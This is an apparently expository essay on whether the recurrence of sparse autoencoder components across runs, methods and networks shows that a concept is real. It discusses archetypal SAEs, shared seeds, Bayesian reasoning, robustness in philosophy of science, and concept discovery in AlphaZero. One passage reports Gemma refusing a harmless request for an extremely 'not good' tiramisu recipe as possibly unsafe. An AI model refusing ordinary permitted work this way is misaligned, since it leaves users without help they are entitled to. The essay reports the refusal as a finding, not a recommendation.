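The recurring components were slightly better for reading concepts and slightly worse on the two tests that switch components off. The differences are small, and the standard SAE already contained many stable components, which limits how much selecting for recurrence could improve the results. Still, if recurrence were a strong sign that a component is real, in the sense of mattering to later computation, the results on those two tests should have improved.

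## What must differ between runs for recurrence to count as evidence

Recurrence is evidence against a source of error only if that source differs between runs. Weighing a bag of flour ten times on a kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too high gives the same wrong answer ten times, and a second scale of the same make may have the same fault. A balance would expose the error because it has no spring. Repeated SAE runs have the same limitation. A new seed changes the starting weights, so a component that recurs probably didn't come from one run's starting weights. But the text, the loss and the network stay the same, and any of them could have produced the same spurious component in both runs.

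Recurrence therefore counts only against explanations that involve something the researchers changed.

### What each kind of repetition can rule out

Each row of the table assumes that researchers change one thing, keep the rest fixed, and find a match well above chance.

| What changes | Explanation that a match makes unlikely | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The component came from one run's random start | The order or choice of texts, the method, a quirk of this network |
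| Data order | It depends on which texts came early or late in training | The choice of texts, the method, a quirk of this network |
| Data sample | It reflects a coincidence in one collection, such as courts and dates always appearing together | Coincidences common to all the collections, the method, a quirk of this network |
| Dictionary size | It is a mixture that appears only when components are scarce or plentiful | Mixtures that lower the loss at every size |
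| Discovery method | It comes from one method's loss or encoder | Assumptions common to all the methods, such as one direction per concept |
| Network, retrained from new weights | It is an accident of one network's training | The network's design and training data |
| Network family | It comes from one network design | Biases in the data that all the networks learned from |

Most of the evidence in the earlier sections belongs to the first row. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Brzozowski and Chung inspected the code of Song and colleagues and found that it also keeps the order fixed.

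Data order could matter because an SAE learns in small steps. If many legal documents came early, while the components were still changing a lot, every run using that order might end up with similar legal components. Lim and colleagues think the shared order probably made their dictionaries easier to match, but they did not test whether the dictionaries would be as stable if the order varied.

Some indirect evidence suggests that dictionaries would still agree if the data order differed between runs. Nelson and colleagues used different seeds for both the starting weights and the training, which drew its batches at random from a pool of 500,000 tokens. Their TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M still had an average cosine of 0.81, about the same as Song and colleagues found with a fixed order. However, the two studies used different settings, and shuffling within a pool leaves the broad order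 of the text unchanged.

A drawback of the lower rows is that real concepts also become harder to match. On Pythia-160M, Choi and colleagues found that a ReLU component for baseball corresponded to several narrower ConSDL components, such as ones for team names and pitching, much like the beer-bottle family in CLIP. Both methods had found baseball, but counting only one-to-one matches could make this look like a failure.

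### Runs that began with the same dictionary

Researchers can also change less between runs than they think. The clearest case is a dispute over the method that *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposed to fix instability.

An ordinary SAE can point a component in any direction. Fel and colleagues argued that this freedom lets small differences between runs grow into very different dictionaries. They therefore required each component to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. For three data points, the hull is the triangle between them, and a component could lie only within that triangle.

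With hundreds of millions of activations, it was impractical to use every data point. Fel and colleagues instead sorted the activations into 32,000 groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and used the centres of the groups. The dictionary is then

D = W C + Λ

where each row of D is a component, each row of C is a centre, and each row of W holds the weights for one component. The last term, Λ, allows small shifts outside the hull. Training changes W and Λ but leaves C fixed.

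Fel and colleagues compared four runs of each method on the image model DINOv2. Matched components had an average cosine of 0.93 for the archetypal SAE and 0.54 for the TopK SAE, although both methods explained about 89 percent of the variance. In *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), a blog post about the work, they wrote that retraining an ordinary SAE replaces almost half of its concepts. An average cosine of 0.54 doesn't mean that almost half of the concepts changed, but the gap between the two methods is large.

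#### What the runs had in common

Brzozowski and Chung examined how the archetypal runs were initialised. The published pseudocode starts with Λ at zero and W as the identity matrix, so each dictionary component starts exactly at the corresponding centre. Since all the runs used the same centres, their dictionaries were identical before training. The encoders and the order of the batches still differed, but the stability score compares only the dictionaries. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison did not start with identical dictionaries.

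Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability from stabilization. Runs are stable if they agree at the end of training. They stabilize if they start from different dictionaries and become more alike. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the components, because a program that returned its starting dictionary without any training would be perfectly stable if every run started from the same one.

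To measure stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on 50 million tokens from Pythia-160M and tracked the distance between the two dictionaries. This distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of each component's best match, averaged over components. Two ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts ended 0.17 apart. Two archetypal SAEs with the usual shared start stayed at zero distance throughout. When the archetypal SAEs started with random values of W and Λ instead, the distance fell from 0.88 to 0.35. The constraint seemed to slow convergence, even though the two runs still shared centres, which should have helped them agree.

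In a second experiment, they separated the constraint from the shared start. The distances in this table come from one-to-one matching.

| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Shared centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
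| Ordinary | Shared centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Two ordinary SAEs that start from the shared centres agree with each other better than two archetypal SAEs do, and they also reconstruct the activations better. Because the runs in each pair begin with identical dictionaries, training can only preserve or reduce their agreement, and here it reduced agreement more with the archetypal constraint than without it.

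These experiments were small. The DINOv2 test used only pictures of rabbits, and the language test used a single layer of one model. Runs that converge more slowly over 50 million tokens might also catch up over billions, so the constraint could still help runs converge in other settings. But the original comparison changed the starting dictionary and the constraint together, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.54 is not evidence for the constraint. The cosines may also look higher than they should, because uncentred activations have that effect, and Brzozowski and Chung found no standardization step in the public code, although Fel and colleagues report standardizing the activations. Nelson and colleagues reached 0.84 on DINOv2 with ordinary TopK SAEs, though with a different dictionary size and training recipe, so an SAE without the constraint can be far more stable than the one in the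 comparison.

The archetypal SAE's fixed start gives people the same dictionary each time they train, which is a practical benefit, but they can get the same benefit from an ordinary SAE by reusing the seed. This repeatability has no bearing on whether the components are real, even if the fixed start is considered part of the method.

There is better evidence for the archetypal SAE from a test that doesn't compare runs. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, trained SAEs on the image model's activations, and measured how accurately the best single component detected whether an object was present. With DINOv2, the archetypal SAE scored 95 percent and the TopK SAE 81 percent. K-means alone scored 77 percent, so the centres don't fully explain the result. Brzozowski and Chung criticise only the stability claim and leave open whether the method has other advantages.

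#### A seed that nobody changed

A similar problem affects Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) had used these SAEs to match components between neighbouring layers, with encouraging results. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed. All the layers of one Gemma 2 model have the same width, so two SAEs with the same size and seed could well have started from the same directions.

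Researchers could catch both problems by comparing the dictionaries before training. At that point the similarity should be no higher than chance.

### How much a match should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a shared bias can weaken the evidence. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 30 percent of components are real, that a real component has a 75 percent chance of matching in another run, and that an unreal one has a 5 percent chance. The probability that a matched component is real is then

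(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.225 / 0.260 = 0.87

One match has raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.87.

Now suppose that half of the unreal components come from a bias that all the runs share, as absorption does, and that these match 90 percent of the time. The chance that a component is unreal and matches rises from 0.035 to

0.35 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.3325

and the probability that a matched component is real falls to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.3325), or 0.40. A component that fails to match has a 10 percent chance of being real without the shared bias and a 17 percent chance with it.

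| Result | Probability of being real, no shared bias | Probability of being real, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rerun | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Match in one rerun | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| No match in one rerun | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Match in all of two reruns | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Match in all of five reruns | above 0.99 | 0.26 |

In the right-hand column, a component that matches in all five reruns is less likely to be real than it was before any reruns. Biased components recur more reliably than real ones in this case, so matching every time is mild evidence of bias. Whether this happens in practice depends on how reliably real concepts recur, which nobody knows.

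We can't tell from the overall recurrence rate which column applies. With the shared bias, 56 percent of all components match in a given rerun, and a matched component has a 40 percent chance of being real. Without the bias, 56 percent would also match if 73 percent of components were real, but a matched component would then have a 98 percent chance of being real.

Repeating the search with a discovery method that lacks the bias can separate these cases. Suppose a component has matched once despite the possible bias, so its probability of being real is 0.40. With the new method, suppose all unreal components match only 5 percent of the time and real ones match 50 percent of the time, since real components are also harder to match across methods, as with baseball. If the component matches, its probability of being real rises to 0.87. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.26. One match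 with the new method therefore restores the probability lost to the shared bias, while more reruns of the old method would only have lowered it.

Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" requirement, because two SAEs that find different mechanisms can't both have found the true one. This holds for whole dictionaries if there is only one true dictionary. For a single component, the failures in this example make it less likely that the component is real, but don't rule it out.

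### Robustness in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science use "robustness" to mean agreement between different ways of reaching a result. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, proposed it as a criterion for what is real. We can trust that a table is there because we can both see and touch it, and sight and touch go wrong in largely unrelated ways.

Wimsatt also warned about illusory robustness, where methods seem independent but share a fault. One of his examples was a set of mathematical models in biology that all implied that natural selection between groups of organisms rarely matters. The biologist Michael Wade had shown that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so their agreement came mostly from those assumptions. The archetypal runs are also a case of illusory robustness, because they share a starting dictionary.

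In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Orzack and Sober (1993) doubted that agreement between models is evidence at all. They were responding to the biologist Richard Levins, who had argued in 1966 that we can trust a result if many models with different simplifications all lead to it. If we knew that one of the models was true, a result common to all of them would have to be true. But usually we know that every model is false in some respect, and then their agreement may reflect something they share rather than something about the world. Orzack and Sober also objected that it is unclear what it means for models to be independent.

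Both objections apply to SAEs. The ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU types all describe an activation as a sum of a few fixed directions. If a network stores a concept as a curve, none of them can represent it as a single component, so agreement between them can't show that the concept has several separate parts.

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, avoids the problem of defining independence. On his account, a new test adds support if it could have given a different result had some rival explanation of the earlier results been true, even if the methods aren't independent in general.

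The history of Brownian motion shows why it matters what differs between repetitions. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water. One explanation was that living matter moves by itself. Repeating the observation with pollen from more plants could not test that explanation, because all pollen comes from living things. Brown then tried powdered glass and minerals, and these particles jiggled too, which showed that the motion did not require living matter.

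Rerunning an SAE with new seeds adds little evidence once the random start is no longer a serious explanation for a component. The last 90 of Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 runs, for example, added almost no evidence beyond the first few about whether a component that nearly always recurs is a mixture.

Schupbach's account is also limited because researchers can only design a test against a rival they have thought of. For example, SAEs had been in use for some time before Chanin and colleagues described absorption, and until then nobody had a reason to check whether a "starts with S" component was missing from "short".

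### Recurrence across separately trained networks

The last two rows of the table require more than one network. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this comparison. It used pairs of language models that divide text into the same tokens, such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M or Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

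The directions of two networks aren't comparable, so Lan and colleagues first paired components by how closely their strengths correlated on the same text. They then tested whether the paired components had the same arrangement. If the components for "anger" and "fear" are close together in one dictionary, for example, their partners should be close together in the other. One of their two measures is the correlation between the distances separating all components in one dictionary and the distances separating their partners in the other. In the middle layers of several model pairs, the arrangements were much more similar than with random pairings.

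This is evidence that related concepts have similar arrangements in different networks, but it doesn't show how many components recur. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common. In their main results, they also discarded pairs in which several components had the same partner. These filters raised the scores. The Pythia models also learned from the same text, so comparing them varied the size and weights of the network but not the data.

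#### Similarity that grows with size

A larger literature compares whole networks without breaking them into components. Much of it concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. If the hypothesis is true, recurrence across networks would be good evidence that a concept is real in the third sense, that it corresponds to something outside the training data.

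Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar the inputs are to one another in each network. It isn't zero for unrelated networks. If both networks produced nothing but random numbers, with n inputs and d dimensions each, CKA would be about

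d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, two networks with nothing in common would have a similarity score of 0.20 if each had 250 dimensions and 0.80 if each had 4,000. Greater width alone would make networks look more alike.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 32-layer networks give 1,024. As with matching components, the best score expected by chance rises with the number of comparisons, and therefore with depth.

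Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassigned one network's activations to different inputs, so that its activation for a picture of a dog might be paired with the other network's activation for a text about a bridge. This destroys the real correspondence but keeps the width, the depth and the number of inputs. Repeating the shuffle many times shows what scores chance can produce. They then rescaled the real score so that anything below a threshold near the top of the chance scores counts as 0 and a perfect score remains 1. When researchers report the best score from many layer pairs, they run the same search on the shuffled data.

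After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for CKA and other measures of overall structure, but it survived for a measure of which inputs are neighbours. For each input, this measure finds the k nearest other inputs in each network and calculates the fraction shared by both. With n inputs, the fraction expected by chance is k/(n − 1) whatever the width of the networks, which is 1 percent for 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs. The distances between neighbours did not agree after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

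Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain why studies of convergence have reached different conclusions. They arrange the criteria for agreement in a mathematical lattice, with stricter criteria higher up. The Platonic hypothesis claims convergence at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it is overlap between neighbours, which is near the bottom. Similarly, two maps could agree about which towns are closest to each other and still disagree about every distance.

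Agreement about neighbours is weak evidence for any particular component. Two networks could both place spaniels near terriers even if an SAE divides the dogs by breed in one network and by size in the other. Testing components requires a comparison like the one by Lan and colleagues, with a chance level that accounts for having searched for the best match.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to inferring that a concept is real because networks converge on it. The objection draws on the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what determines the content of a representation. If something in the mind responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night, its responses alone don't settle whether it represents "horse" and is sometimes wrong, or represents "horse or cow on a dark night" and is always right. The same question would remain open if several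 networks responded in the same way. The paper suggests that without a stronger criterion, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlations for genuine representation.

Agreement that survives the shuffling test is unlikely to be luck, but it could still come from a bias that the networks share. Agreement between an image model and a language model is better evidence against such a bias than agreement between two language models, since a quirk of written text should not appear in photographs. But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so both models could still learn the same bias from those choices.

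## What recurrence would have to show for a concept with no human name

Chanin and colleagues could tell that their "starts with S" component was wrong about "short" because anyone can check the spelling. If the component had represented something people have no word for, nobody could have said which inputs were missing, and the gap would have looked like part of the concept.

When a concept is familiar, researchers can check more than whether it recurs. They can compare a component with labelled examples, or strengthen it and see whether the output changes as expected. Both checks need someone who already knows the concept, so researchers have to rely much more on recurrence when the concept is unfamiliar. But biases shared across runs can produce recurrence on their own. Unfamiliar concepts may also be rare, in which case a real one could easily be missing from other runs.

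### The pull of familiar words

The language model that describes a component can only use existing words. Suppose a component is active on 100 passages, of which 80 express regret and 20 have nothing obvious in common. The language model will probably label it "regret". Researchers then test this description on those 100 passages and on 100 others where the component is inactive, as Paulo and Belrose did. If none of the others express regret, the description is right for 180 of the 200 passages, a high score of 0.90. The 20 unexplained passages count as errors, though they may be the only sign that the component represents something other than regret.

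*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) points out that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" in 2017 because it tracked sentiment fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues think the network's version of sentiment probably differs systematically from the human one, and that the familiar name discourages people from looking for the differences.

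A name can also make a component seem more real than the evidence warrants. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators using factor analysis tend to name their factors and then treat them as things that exist apart from the measurements. Everitt considers "verbal ability" only shorthand for the correlations between certain tests.

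Familiar words can also make a recurrence test misleading. Suppose a second run has a component that is active on the same 80 passages about regret, plus 20 passages that differ from the first component's other 20. Only the familiar part has recurred, but the components look like a good match because they get the same description and share 80 of the 120 passages on which either is active, or 67 percent. To test the unfamiliar part, researchers would have to set aside the passages about regret and compare the rest, where the overlap is zero.

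### What a match would have to show

For an unnamed concept, the matching components from two runs must at least be active on the same inputs. Similar directions don't guarantee this. In the synthetic data of Choi and colleagues, with about 6,000 equally frequent directions, the TopK SAE's components had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true directions, but their strengths had a correlation of only 0.61 with the true strengths. If a concept has a name, someone may notice that the examples don't fit it. An unnamed concept is defined only by its examples, so if those differ between runs, there is little reason to say that the same concept came back.

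The overlap also has to be higher than chance would produce, and the overlap expected by chance depends on how often the components are active. Two unrelated components that are each active on half of all inputs will share about a third of the inputs on which either is active. If each is active on 1 percent of inputs, that share falls to about 0.5 percent. An overlap of 30 percent is therefore unremarkable for the first pair but striking for the second. The random control should be active as often as the component being tested. It should also go through the same search, because a researcher who picks the most intriguing of 16,384 components has had many chances to find one that looks intriguing by luck.

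The match should also hold with new data, another discovery method and a retrained network, because a bias in any of these can produce a consistent component that nobody can describe, which is what a researcher hopes to find. This probably happened with the rare components in the replication of Anthropic's work.

A component that passes these tests could still be a mixture of familiar concepts, like the merged component for courts and dates. It should therefore help predict something that the familiar concepts together can't. Researchers could predict an outcome from the known concepts, then add the new component and see whether predictions on fresh data improve. The outcome could be the network's answer or a measurement of the world, depending on which sense of "real" is in question.

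Whether a component looks new depends on how known concepts are allowed to combine. Suppose half of all shapes are blue and half are square, independently, and a component is active only on blue squares. The best weighted sum of "blue" and "square" explains two thirds of the component's variation. The remaining third would look like a new concept, and it would recur in every run. Multiplying the two concepts explains all of the variation. But if researchers allow every possible combination of thousands of known concepts, they can explain almost anything, so they need to limit each combination to a few concepts.

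### Calibrating on concepts that have names

Researchers could decide how much recurrence to demand by measuring how often concepts they already know recur. *Asking without Telling* (2020) makes a similar comparison, using a method that finds categories inside language models without giving the models labels for them. The method found stable categories in the models BERT and ELMo. Some matched known distinctions, such as whether a name belongs to a person, while others went beyond the standard labels, such as a split between large and small numbers. Finding the known categories gave some reason to take the others seriously.

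A component's failure to recur is strong evidence against its being a real concept only if training runs usually find real concepts of that prevalence. Calibration on known concepts of the same prevalence could also show how often runs find them.

Known concepts show how often real concepts recur, but researchers also need to know how often spurious ones do. Synthetic data can provide both rates. However, recovery in the synthetic data of Choi and colleagues depended heavily on the settings, and they don't know which setting is most like a real network.

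The recurrence rate for named concepts may also be too high a standard for unnamed ones. People tend to name what they often need to talk about. Peng and colleagues mention the Swadesh list, a linguists' list of concepts with words in essentially all languages, such as "river", "knee" and "to drink". Researchers can correct for this by comparing concepts of equal prevalence. But language models are also trained on the names themselves, which is harder to correct for. The word "river" appears in many passages about rivers and gives every SAE run an easy signal to find, which a concept without a name lacks.

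AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw human games or commentary, so it could not have picked up human concepts from its training data. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could still be predicted from the network's activations, and that an unsupervised method found several factors people could interpret. Recurrence rates for the human concepts in AlphaZero would be a better guide to unnamed concepts than rates from a language model, which learns from human text.

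Researchers would also need to start from a list of concepts rather than from the components they happen to recognise. Otherwise they will leave out known concepts that an SAE represents badly, and the rate will again be too high. Even a careful calibration relies on unnamed concepts being like named ones in other respects, and they may not be. People may have failed to name some of them because they are spread over many situations that don't look alike.

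### New concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tried to find chess concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't have, and to teach them to some of the world's best players. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with weaker ones its search had also explored. They looked for directions along which the network's activations were higher at every step of the chosen continuation than in the weaker ones. Of these directions, they took the one with the smallest sum of the absolute values of its components, which favours directions that use few of the network's units.

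Suppose the activation has only three numbers, and subtracting the activation for a rejected continuation from the one for the chosen continuation gives (0, 4, −2). Suppose the concept's direction v must have a dot product of at least 1 with this difference. The smallest solution is (0, 0.25, 0). A second rejected continuation gives the difference (3, −1, −2), and the first solution fails on it. The smallest solution for both is (0, 0, −0.5). Each additional comparison leaves fewer directions that work. Schut and colleagues used many comparisons to reduce noise.

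This is a convex problem, so it has no separate low points where a search could get stuck. Solving it again for the same position and network would normally give the same direction. Even perfect recurrence across seeds would therefore be no evidence that the direction was a real concept. Only recurrence across different positions or networks could provide that evidence.

#### Filters for teachability and novelty

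The researchers concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, taken from different stages of training, disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 percent against the other. Choosing these positions made the concepts more likely to be advanced, but many of the directions still applied to only one position or were already familiar.

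Schut and colleagues removed candidate concepts that didn't generalise by testing whether another network could learn them. For each candidate, they collected positions, called prototypes, in which the concept's direction distinguished AlphaZero's chosen continuation from a weaker one. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version's moves on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

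The student learned much faster from a concept's prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. However, students taught with prototypes also did better when tested on random positions than students taught with random positions. Some of the benefit therefore came from prototypes being instructive in general, not from the particular concept.

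For the novelty filter, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from games between human grandmasters through the network, and found the main directions along which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could reconstruct it better than the same number of directions from the human games, however many they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

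In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. But the candidate concepts came from AlphaZero's play, so we might expect them to fit its games slightly better even if they were familiar to people. The filter measures whether a pattern is unusual in human games, which isn't quite the same as whether people have the concept.

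#### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles made from the prototypes. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
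| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47 percent afterwards. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If 2 concepts lost at least one puzzle each and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is still more than chance would usually produce, but by a smaller margin than the reported error implies.

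It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop that it will soon have to retreat. The attack provokes Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and this small weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

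They also acknowledge that the solutions may only have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to priming. A control group that studied strong but unrelated AlphaZero moves could have tested this, but the researchers used such a control only for the student network.

#### Whether the concepts recur

Schut and colleagues don't report testing whether a separately trained AlphaZero would have the same concepts. All the concepts came from one network, and the student network was an earlier stage of the same training run. The first version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), varies random seeds only in a test of concepts for chess pieces, which people already know. Each grandmaster received a different set of concepts, so the concepts didn't recur across people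 either. The evidence that people can learn any given concept comes from one player and about eight puzzles.

Successful teaching shows that examples of the concept contain enough information for a learner to handle new cases. Recurrence can't show this, because a match between two runs shows only that a method found the same thing twice, even if the thing is useless. Schut and colleagues found that random directions gave the student no improvement, so the teaching test also filters out many artifacts.

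But teaching doesn't show that the concept is a single idea. If a direction mixed two chess ideas, its prototypes would illustrate both, and a student could learn both and pass. A student can also pick up the teacher's mistakes, since students pass by agreeing with AlphaZero. In chess, people can detect such mistakes by playing the moves out and seeing who wins. In other subjects, they would need an experiment or some other result that doesn't come from the network.

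### Coining a word for the concept

The grandmasters learned the concepts from puzzles, without any words for them. Hewitt and colleagues propose that people should instead coin new words to use with the model. Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary, puts it into prompts and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, until the responses have the intended property.

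In one experiment, the researchers used this method to learn what Google's Gemma model rates as a good response. Gemma wrote several answers to each instruction and scored them, and the researchers trained the new word to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. They then asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, and for responses that were "extremely not". Gemma scored the first group 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second 3.2.

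The training had not included the word "not". Yet when the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in the new sense, Gemma refused, saying it might be unsafe. Gemma often scored refusals lowest. Most people would expect a request for a bad recipe to produce a recipe, so the new word revealed something about Gemma's standard that the ordinary word "good" would have hidden.

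Another test of an unnamed concept is whether a word trained to stand for it has a predictable effect in sentences that were not used in training. If it does, the word has captured more than a pattern in the training examples. Researchers could also train the word again from another starting point and compare the effects of the two versions in new sentences.

A paragraph that correctly predicts when a component will be active is as good a test of whether a concept is real as a single word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe a new concept at length, but argue that the description would be too cumbersome to combine with other ideas, as "house" combines in "houseboat" and "courthouse". That is a good argument for coining words, but it has little to do with whether the concept is real.

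A model's own explanation of a new word can be accurate and still make little sense to people. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a new word that made a small Gemma model answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". They tested "lack" in prompts in place of the new word and called it a "machine-only synonym" because it influenced the model in a way that people would not expect. Researchers can therefore learn more about an unfamiliar concept by using its description in a prompt and observing the effect than by judging whether the description sounds right.

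### When two learners must share a concept

Recurrence between networks would be easier to interpret if we knew when to expect it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about this for two idealised learners, Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them using different latent variables, which are unobserved quantities in their models of the world. The result concerns when Alice can be sure that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever his are.

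Wentworth and Lorell assume that each learner's latent variables fully explain the connection between the two observations. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

They call this condition mediation. They prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when Λ also meets a second condition, redundancy, which requires that either observation is enough to determine it:

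Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

For example, suppose two cards always have the same colour, and each has its own random digit. Colour is a natural latent, because either card reveals it and the digits are unrelated once we know it. Bob may have no concept of colour and sort the pairs by the whole first card, so that "red 0" and "red 7" are different categories. But his category determines the colour, so Alice's concept, colour, is a function of his.

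The example also shows why redundancy is necessary. Bob can use either card as his latent variable, because each trivially explains everything it shares with the other. If Alice's concept must be a function of whatever Bob chooses, each card alone has to determine it. Conversely, anything that can be learned from each card separately is part of what connects them, so any full explanation of the connection must include it.

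The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this. The second batch almost determines the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Temperature is a more practical example, because we can learn the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any sizeable region, and once we know it, the details of distant regions are nearly independent.

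None of this depends on the concept having a name. For example, the language of a document is easy to identify from either half. The halves also share a topic, so language doesn't fully explain the connection between them, but any latent variables that do must determine the language. Researchers could therefore check whether they can read an unnamed concept from each half of a document on its own. If they can, there is reason to expect other good models of those documents to contain the same information.

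But real networks may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Two networks rarely make exactly the same predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell note that some sets of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also doesn't require the learners' shared predictions to be right. If courts and dates always appeared together in the documents, a concept that merged the two could meet the conditions in both networks.

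Even when the guarantee holds, Alice's concept only has to be a function of Bob's concepts, not one of them. An SAE trained on Bob might return 20 components, one for each pairing of two colours and ten digits, with none for "red" alone. A search for a single matching component would fail, although adding up the ten red components would recover the concept exactly. A recurrence test for an unnamed concept should therefore also check whether a simple combination of the other network's components can predict it.

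### A concept that only one network has

A concept that no other network contains in any form may still be true and useful. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch word "gezelligheid", for a warm, sociable cosiness, and the Korean "jeong", for an affection that develops over time. The lack of a good English equivalent for either word doesn't mean that Dutch and Korean speakers are mistaken about their own experience. The Swadesh list, which shows the concepts most languages need, was never meant to show which concepts are real.

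A more capable network may also have a concept because it has learned something that others have missed. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and it went on to win that game. Whether other programs of the time could find the same idea would have been a poor test of the move. Schut and colleagues used similar reasoning when they looked for positions where a weaker version of AlphaZero chose a different move from a stronger one. They treated the weaker network's failure to find the move as a reason to investigate. A retrained network is therefore a fair test of an advanced concept only if it is about as capable as the original.

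Most candidates found in only one network will probably be worthless, and testing them takes a lot of time. The grandmasters had time for only 13 concepts. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are real, and that a real concept has a 30 percent chance of recurring in a retrained network while a spurious one has a 2 percent chance. About 26 candidates will recur, and 6 of those will be real. Testing these first makes sense when time is limited, because nearly a quarter of them are real, compared with 2 percent of the full list. But 14 of the 20 real concepts will not recur.

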